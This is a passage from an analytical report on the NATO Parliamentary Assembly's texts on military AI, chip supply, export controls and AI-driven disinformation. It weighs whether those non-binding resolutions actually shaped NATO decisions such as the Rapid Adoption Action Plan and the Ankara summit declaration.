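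That text became Resolution 493. In it, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2024) called AI a "force multiplier", something that makes existing forces more effective, and listed AI and semiconductors among the markets that China aims to dominate. AI depends on semiconductor chips. Developers train a large model by running vast numbers of calculations on thousands of chips at once, and an army then needs more chips to use it. Chips with smaller components can generally do more calculations with the same amount of electricity, which matters in a data centre and even more in a drone that has to recognise a target on battery power.

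According to the resolution, at least 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, those below ten nanometres, is in Taiwan. China claims the island, and a blockade or an invasion could cut off most of the supply to civilian companies and armed forces. The Assembly gave neither a source nor a year for the figure, which doesn't cover the older types of chip that many weapons use. The Assembly welcomed investments in new factories in North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, which should reduce Taiwan's share as they open.

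Njáll Trausti Friðbertsson of Iceland wrote a separate report on semiconductors for the Science and Technology Committee. Ágnes Vadai presented it in Montréal in his absence, and the committee adopted it unanimously. The Bundestag minutes list three conclusions: Allies should further reduce their dependence on China, move faster on NATO's roadmap for securing military supply chains, and strengthen cooperation between NATO and the EU.

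Dependence on China and dependence on Taiwan need different remedies. An Ally that stops buying Chinese components may buy more from Taiwan and become more vulnerable to a blockade of the island. A new factory in Arizona or Saxony reduces that risk, but it may still need raw materials from China. In Resolution 493 the Assembly asked for closer work with Indo-Pacific partners to secure critical inputs, which could help with both kinds of dependence.

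The Assembly's requests on export controls are more detailed. It asked allies to coordinate controls on new dual-use technologies, because a ban by one country achieves little if another sells the same technology. It also asked them to screen investments in both directions, so that a Chinese investor cannot acquire a sensitive technology by buying the company that owns it, and a Western investor does not finance its development in China. The Assembly acknowledged that traders resell restricted goods through countries with weak rules, and complained that Western governments had put too few resources into enforcement.

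But the Assembly also warned against outright protectionism and against controls so strict that they hinder innovation or raise prices. It did not say where the line should be. A useful answer would name particular chips or machines, but an Assembly of 32 countries with very different industries would struggle to agree on a list. The resolution also omits an objection to strict controls. Baldwin described independence from Western technology as one of China's most fundamental ambitions, and a ban helps Chinese companies achieve it by protecting their home market. Controls may therefore slow China down now but create a stronger competitor later. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how long China would need to catch up and what the Allies do in the meantime.

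The Assembly has since become more concerned about what China supplies to Russia. In Resolution 499 it said it was deeply troubled by China's role in providing dual-use technologies, microelectronics and satellite imagery for the war. The Science and Technology Committee's main report for 2026, by Þórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörð Gylfadóttir of Iceland, was to deal with research security, which means protecting universities and laboratories against unwanted transfers of knowledge. In her abstract she warns that NATO's research base is only as well protected as its weakest link, and recognises that research security conflicts with academic freedom and rapid adoption. Søndergaard had told the committee in 2025 that balancing these aims required deliberate political choices.

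### AI and disinformation

Most of what the Assembly has said about disinformation is not about AI. Resolution 498, which the Committee on Democracy and Security presented in October 2025, is a broad text on foreign interference that mentions AI in only two places. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern that authoritarian regimes misuse AI and social media to increase the "scale, speed and impact" of their interference. One of the resolution's twelve requests is that governments regulate technologies, particularly social media platforms and AI, to prevent their misuse in hostile information operations, while protecting free speech.

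That request is more direct than anything the Assembly has asked for on weapons. It asked governments to regulate, whereas on military AI it asked them only to support norms and standards. One likely reason is that parliaments already make laws for media companies and elections, while governments guard their control over military equipment.

The other requests are not specific to AI. The Assembly wanted governments to identify those behind interference faster and impose sanctions on them, to make foreign funding of parties and media more transparent, and to teach citizens of all ages to recognise manipulation. It also asked governments to make their societies more resilient, using part of the 1.5 per cent of GDP that Allies have promised for wider security needs.

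AI-generated content had come up a year earlier in Montréal, when Aleš Rezar asked Clement about disinformation. According to the Bundestag minutes, Clement answered that it was important to strengthen institutions and people's media literacy. Media literacy helps people spot crude fakes, but even a careful viewer may find nothing wrong with a good one. People then have to judge a video by who published it, so they need institutions they trust.

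During the debates in Ljubljana, Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, warned the committee about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. She suggested that the law could require watermarks on AI-generated content, and said that the same rules should apply to every platform. She opposed restricting anonymity online, even though bots and fake profiles remained a problem. A watermark rule would help with ordinary users of commercial AI tools, but much less with a foreign intelligence service, which can run its own model and leave the watermark out.

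Viviane Teitelbaum of Belgium presented a report on Chinese disinformation, which the committee adopted unanimously. She said China had expanded efforts once aimed at its own population into a global strategy to undermine democracies and promote its model of government. Its tools included AI, state media and social platforms. At the same meeting, Keir Giles of the British think tank Chatham House said Russia was increasingly working through private channels, where outsiders can see less of its activity. Asked about the Brexit referendum, he said Russia had wanted to sow discord rather than bring about a particular result.

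If Giles is right, it is hard to measure whether such operations work, because a society's divisions may have arisen without them. The same problem affects the claim about AI in Resolution 498. AI makes it cheaper to produce false material and translate it into many languages, so the scale and speed of interference can grow. But its impact may not grow, because people have limited attention and may ignore most of what they see. The Assembly cited no evidence on whether it does.

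Several delegates were more worried that measures against disinformation would restrict civil liberties. Teitelbaum asked Dimitrios Kairidis of Greece, who wrote the committee's report on cybersecurity in elections, how governments could fight interference without endangering citizens' freedoms. Matej Tonin, by then a member of the European Parliament, asked him what to do about social media algorithms before elections, and Kairidis called for more regulation and transparency. Oğuz Üçüncü of Türkiye asked where the fight against disinformation begins to violate civil rights. According to the Bundestag minutes, Giles replied that each democracy should decide for itself. Kairidis wanted to harmonise national laws on disinformation, which would be difficult if allies set different limits.

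Resolution 498 is about democratic institutions and public debate. It does not use the term "cognitive warfare", which covers efforts to change how an opponent's population or leaders perceive, think and decide. The resolution's subject overlaps with cognitive warfare when a foreign state spreads false stories before an election. But cognitive warfare would also include a fake order that leads a general to move troops to the wrong place, and the resolution offers little help against that.

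## How do its texts reach NATO governments, and do governments act on them?

The Assembly's texts are not binding, so they can have an effect only if they reach people with the power to act on them, at NATO headquarters or in national parliaments.

### From the Assembly to governments

The spring declarations leave leaders little time to act before a summit. The Assembly adopted Declaration 490 on 27 May 2024, six weeks before the Washington summit, and Declaration 496 on 26 May 2025, four weeks before the summit in The Hague. By that stage diplomats have usually negotiated much of the outcome, so a declaration can support an existing proposal but will rarely add a new one. Declaration 496 contains 32 requests. The leaders' declaration in The Hague, which Taylor's *Annotated 2025 NATO Summit Declaration* describes as the shortest in the history of NATO summits, was too short to address most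 of them.

Delegates also meet the people they are trying to influence, including the North Atlantic Council and the Secretary General, who takes questions at their sessions. The Dutch delegation's report on Ljubljana, published by the Staten-Generaal (2026), calls this the "usual" question hour. In June 2026 the Assembly co-organised a summit of Allied legislators in Istanbul, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO lawmakers set to have own summit before Ankara event* (2026). NATO's Deputy Secretary General, Radmila Shekerinska, attended to discuss preparations for the leaders' meeting in Ankara.

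The Secretary General's written replies are the only formal answer the Assembly gets. David Hobbs, then the head of its secretariat, told Canada's defence committee in February 2018 that it was now "unthinkable" for the Assembly not to receive one, according to openparliament.ca (2018). He said that in each reply NATO explained what it thought of a recommendation and what it was doing about it. At the same hearing, Leona Alleslev, who later wrote the Assembly's draft report on defence innovation, pointed out that NATO had no real obligation to respond or to adopt anything.

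The replies to the 2019 resolutions, published in NATO (2020), are less informative than Hobbs suggested. Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, answered six resolutions four months after the Assembly adopted them. In its resolution on cyber security, the Assembly had asked for a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019. Stoltenberg welcomed the resolution and listed what NATO had done on cyber defence since 2014, nearly all of it decided before the resolution, but he did not mention the doctrine. If NATO followed the same practice, it should have replied to Resolution 495 on military AI in early 2025. That reply would show which of the resolution's ten requests NATO was willing to discuss.

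National delegations also report to their own parliaments. Darya Safai's report on Ljubljana for the Belgian delegation, *Parlementaire Assemblee van de NAVO*, includes the adopted texts as annexes. A defence committee member can ask the minister whether the government agrees with a request in those texts. NATO owes the Assembly no more than a polite reply, but ministers have to answer such questions from their own parliaments, provided a member reads the annexes and asks.

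Legislators have the most power when they vote on their own country's budget. Mark Rutte reminded them in Berlin on 23 November 2026 that "the power of the purse is the purview of parliaments" (The Brussels Times, *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech*, 2026). Stoltenberg had once told the Assembly that NATO was "totally dependent" on legislators making the right decisions.

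Both men were encouraging parliaments to pay for defence, and Rutte spoke of "billions flowing in" for new contracts. But a parliament could also use its power over the budget to withhold money from an AI targeting system until the defence ministry showed how it had tested the system. That would do more than another resolution on ethical guidelines. Each parliament would have to act separately, though, and in most European parliaments the governing parties pass the government's budget largely unchanged. The US Congress has more room to attach conditions, since it often rewrites the president's budget.

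### Agreement is not influence

If the Assembly asks for something in May and NATO leaders agree to it in June, the leaders may have listened, both groups may have reacted to the same war, or the legislators may have asked for something they already knew was coming. To distinguish between these explanations, one has to compare the date and wording of the request with those of the decision and check whether NATO had already begun the work. If it had, the request did not start the work, though it may have helped it along. This test can miss informal influence, because a delegate may persuade an official months before the Assembly votes.

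The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (2022) compares 21 Assembly recommendations with NATO's newly adopted Strategic Concept, the document that sets the alliance's overall direction. It finds broad agreement, often describing NATO's text as "echoing" or "mirroring" the Assembly's, but does not check what NATO was already doing. It says the Strategic Concept includes a commitment to principles of responsible use for new technologies, "as urged by the Assembly". However, NATO had published its AI principles four months before the Assembly's Standing Committee approved the recommendations in February 2022. The brief also cites DIANA and the innovation fund, which leaders had agreed to launch in June 2021. It reports failures more openly, listing several requests that NATO did not take up, such as a long-term minimum for defence spending.

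### The Rapid Adoption Action Plan

In Declaration 496, the Assembly urged leaders to agree on "an ambitious Rapid Adoption Action Plan" to get new technology into service faster. A month later, in The Hague, leaders endorsed a plan with that name. Under the plan, Allies should generally take no more than 24 months to adopt a new technological product.

The identical name is a reason to doubt that the Assembly had much to do with the plan. Legislators with a new idea would have described what they wanted, but the Assembly used an official-sounding title and said almost nothing about the content. The 32 governments are also unlikely to have drafted and agreed on such a plan within four weeks, so NATO was almost certainly working on it before the vote in Dayton. The Assembly's interest in the problem does go back to Alleslev's draft report of 2020, however, and may have helped build support.

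The word "ambitious" is too vague to be a standard for judging the result. Two years is quick for a ministry used to ordering warships but slow for drones, because makers in Ukraine change their designs within months to get around jamming.

Other requests in the same declaration follow this pattern. For example, the Assembly asked for a revised strategy against hybrid warfare, which mixes military pressure with sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Defence Ministers Meeting June 2025* (2025) lists a new strategy among the results of a meeting on 5 June, only ten days after the declaration.

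The Assembly also wanted a spending target "well beyond 2% of GDP", and leaders agreed on 5 per cent, divided between core military needs and related investments. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), by the Polish think tank OSW, describes the target as Rutte's proposal and a compromise made under American pressure. According to NATO (2025), Rutte had outlined both parts to the delegates in Dayton on the day they voted, so they knew of the proposal before they sent their request.

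### A centre that NATO has not created

The Centre for Democratic Resilience is a better test because the Assembly promoted it long before NATO planned to create it. It is only loosely connected to AI, through disinformation. In Resolution 457, adopted in London in 2019, the Assembly asked governments to consider a coordination centre within NATO to help members strengthen their democratic institutions. The rapporteur was Gerald Connolly, the American who objected to the sanctions report at the same session. Stoltenberg's reply to the resolution covered defence spending, the European Union and partnerships, but did not mention the centre.

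The idea also had support outside the Assembly. In November 2020 the NATO Reflection Group, an expert group appointed by Stoltenberg, proposed a centre of excellence for democratic resilience in its report *NATO 2030* (2020). The Assembly recommended its own version for the Strategic Concept, but leaders left it out. In September 2022 the Assembly insisted that the centre had "near-unanimous support among Allied governments". In May 2024 it asked for the centre in both declarations it adopted in Sofia, published in its *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024). That November, a senior NATO official told the Assembly that Allies had no consensus on the centre. The Assembly asked again in Declaration 496, but the leaders' declaration in The Hague did not mention it.

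One government can block a decision in the North Atlantic Council, so a proposal can have near-unanimous support and still lack consensus. The likely reason for an objection is in Resolution 454, also from 2019, in which the Assembly asked governments to consider having a NATO body monitor the democratic credentials of member states. Any government facing criticism over its courts or press would expect to be among the first monitored. Stoltenberg answered that the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe were "well placed" to do such work. By 2024 the Assembly was describing the centre as a platform for sharing resources and good practice, which ought to have been easier to accept, but governments still did not agree.

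### Allies and a treaty on autonomous weapons

The Assembly affirmed in 2024 that the world needed a convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons. NATO has no vote on such a convention, so each Ally argues and votes for itself. In his 2020 reply on cyber security, Stoltenberg wrote that "NATO itself does not set norms" and that it supports work on them elsewhere, such as at the UN.

In 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Almost all Allies, including the United States, voted for it, and Türkiye abstained. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution that went further, calling on negotiators in Geneva to complete the elements of a possible instrument with a view to future negotiations. Most European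 Allies supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

Allies that favour new rules disagree about what those rules should be. In Geneva, France, Germany and Norway have backed a two-part approach in which states would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate the rest. The United States has long argued that existing law covers these weapons and that states should concentrate on applying it. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a treaty there.

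Willing governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because of the threat from Russia. Governments that have just left one weapons ban will probably be reluctant to join another, especially if they think Russia will keep the weapon. This makes it hard to credit the Assembly with any influence on the subject. Within a year of the Assembly's vote in Montréal, the United States had moved from supporting a weak UN resolution to opposing a stronger one.

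### Where NATO's AI principles came from

NATO adopted its first AI strategy two years after Matej Tonin's report, so the report could have influenced it, but there is little documentary evidence that it did. None of the six resolutions that Stoltenberg answered in 2020 dealt with AI, so he had no occasion to respond to Tonin's conclusions. NATO governments had also agreed a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies in 2019, before they could have had time to consider the report, which the committee adopted that October.

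The wording of NATO's six AI principles of 2021 suggests that they came from the US Department of Defense. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's principles cover nearly the same ground, often in the same words, with lawfulness as the main addition. Tonin's two conclusions, on investment and on the gap between Allies, are nothing like NATO's principles.

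Tonin may still have influenced the strategy in another way. He became Slovenia's defence minister in March 2020 and still held the post when NATO's defence ministers adopted the strategy in October 2021, so the group that approved it included someone who had spent a year studying military AI as a legislator. This does not prove that he changed the text, but it shows why a search for matching sentences can overlook part of what the Assembly does.

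### What leaders agreed in Ankara

In Vilnius in June 2026, the Assembly adopted its declaration for the Ankara summit, about five weeks before leaders met on 7 and 8 July. Its requests from 2024 and 2025 are a fairer test of whether governments act on its texts, because governments had time to consider them.

In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO leaders said they were developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud is a shared computing network on which different countries' forces can store data and run software. If it works, it would address two of the obstacles that the Assembly identified in Resolution 495: mismatched data and systems that do not connect. Adopting powerful AI models also fits the Assembly's wish for faster adoption of AI.

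The Ankara sentence leaves out the Assembly's conditions. It includes no commitment to a minimum level of AI for smaller Allies, and it doesn't mention testing the models or human control. It also drops the word "responsible", although NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 had called for "responsible adoption". Summit declarations are brief and the six principles still apply, so these omissions don't change the rules. But they do indicate that governments thought the call for adoption was more worth repeating than the conditions.

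Leaders also said they were investing in uncrewed systems and in air and missile defence, both of which the Assembly had asked for in October 2025. NATO presented these investments as part of meeting its capability targets, which set out the forces each Ally should provide. Defence ministers had agreed new targets in June 2025, four months before the Assembly's resolutions, so in this case too NATO had probably chosen its direction before the Assembly made its requests.

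### Influence on legislators instead of governments

If its recommendations rarely change what NATO does, the Assembly may mainly affect its own members. In *Masters and Novices* (2004), Trine Flockhart studied how the Assembly helped socialise legislators from Central and Eastern Europe after the Cold War. Socialisation here means that newcomers learn a group's norms by taking part in its work and come to regard them as their own. The "masters" in the title are the experienced Western delegates.

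Something similar could happen with military AI. A delegate who knows little about it hears NATO's chief scientist, debates a report and goes home using terms like "interoperability". This can leave legislators better informed, but the ideas come mostly from NATO, so adopting them does not count as parliamentary influence on the alliance.

A third view is that the Assembly works mainly by strengthening domestic oversight. Delegates learn what other countries are buying and what NATO expects of their own government, and can then question ministers who would otherwise know far more than they do. This seems the most promising account for military AI, since the most important decisions, such as whether to buy a targeting system and who must approve a strike, are made nationally. Confirming it would require finding parliamentary questions, amendments or budget conditions that trace back to an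 Assembly session, and Rutte's remark about the power of the purse includes no such examples.

Sceptics object that the Assembly mostly echoes NATO, and the two institutions do share people. Mircea Geoană, then NATO's Deputy Secretary General, told delegates that he had once served in Romania's delegation and still considered himself one of them (*Speech by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană*, 2023). Benedetta Berti was director of policy planning in the NATO Secretary General's office when the Standing Committee elected her to run the Assembly's secretariat (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *The Assembly's next Secretary General and transition arrangements*, 2025). An official with her background knows which requests NATO can accept. That should make the Assembly's texts more realistic, but it may also make them less likely to ask for anything NATO would find awkward.

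Delegates campaigned for years for a Centre for Democratic Resilience that NATO had not agreed to, which is the clearest evidence that the Assembly does more than repeat NATO's positions. That is harder to show on technology. But even repeating NATO's positions can be useful to governments, because a legislator who has voted for a higher spending target in Dayton may find it awkward to vote against the money at home.
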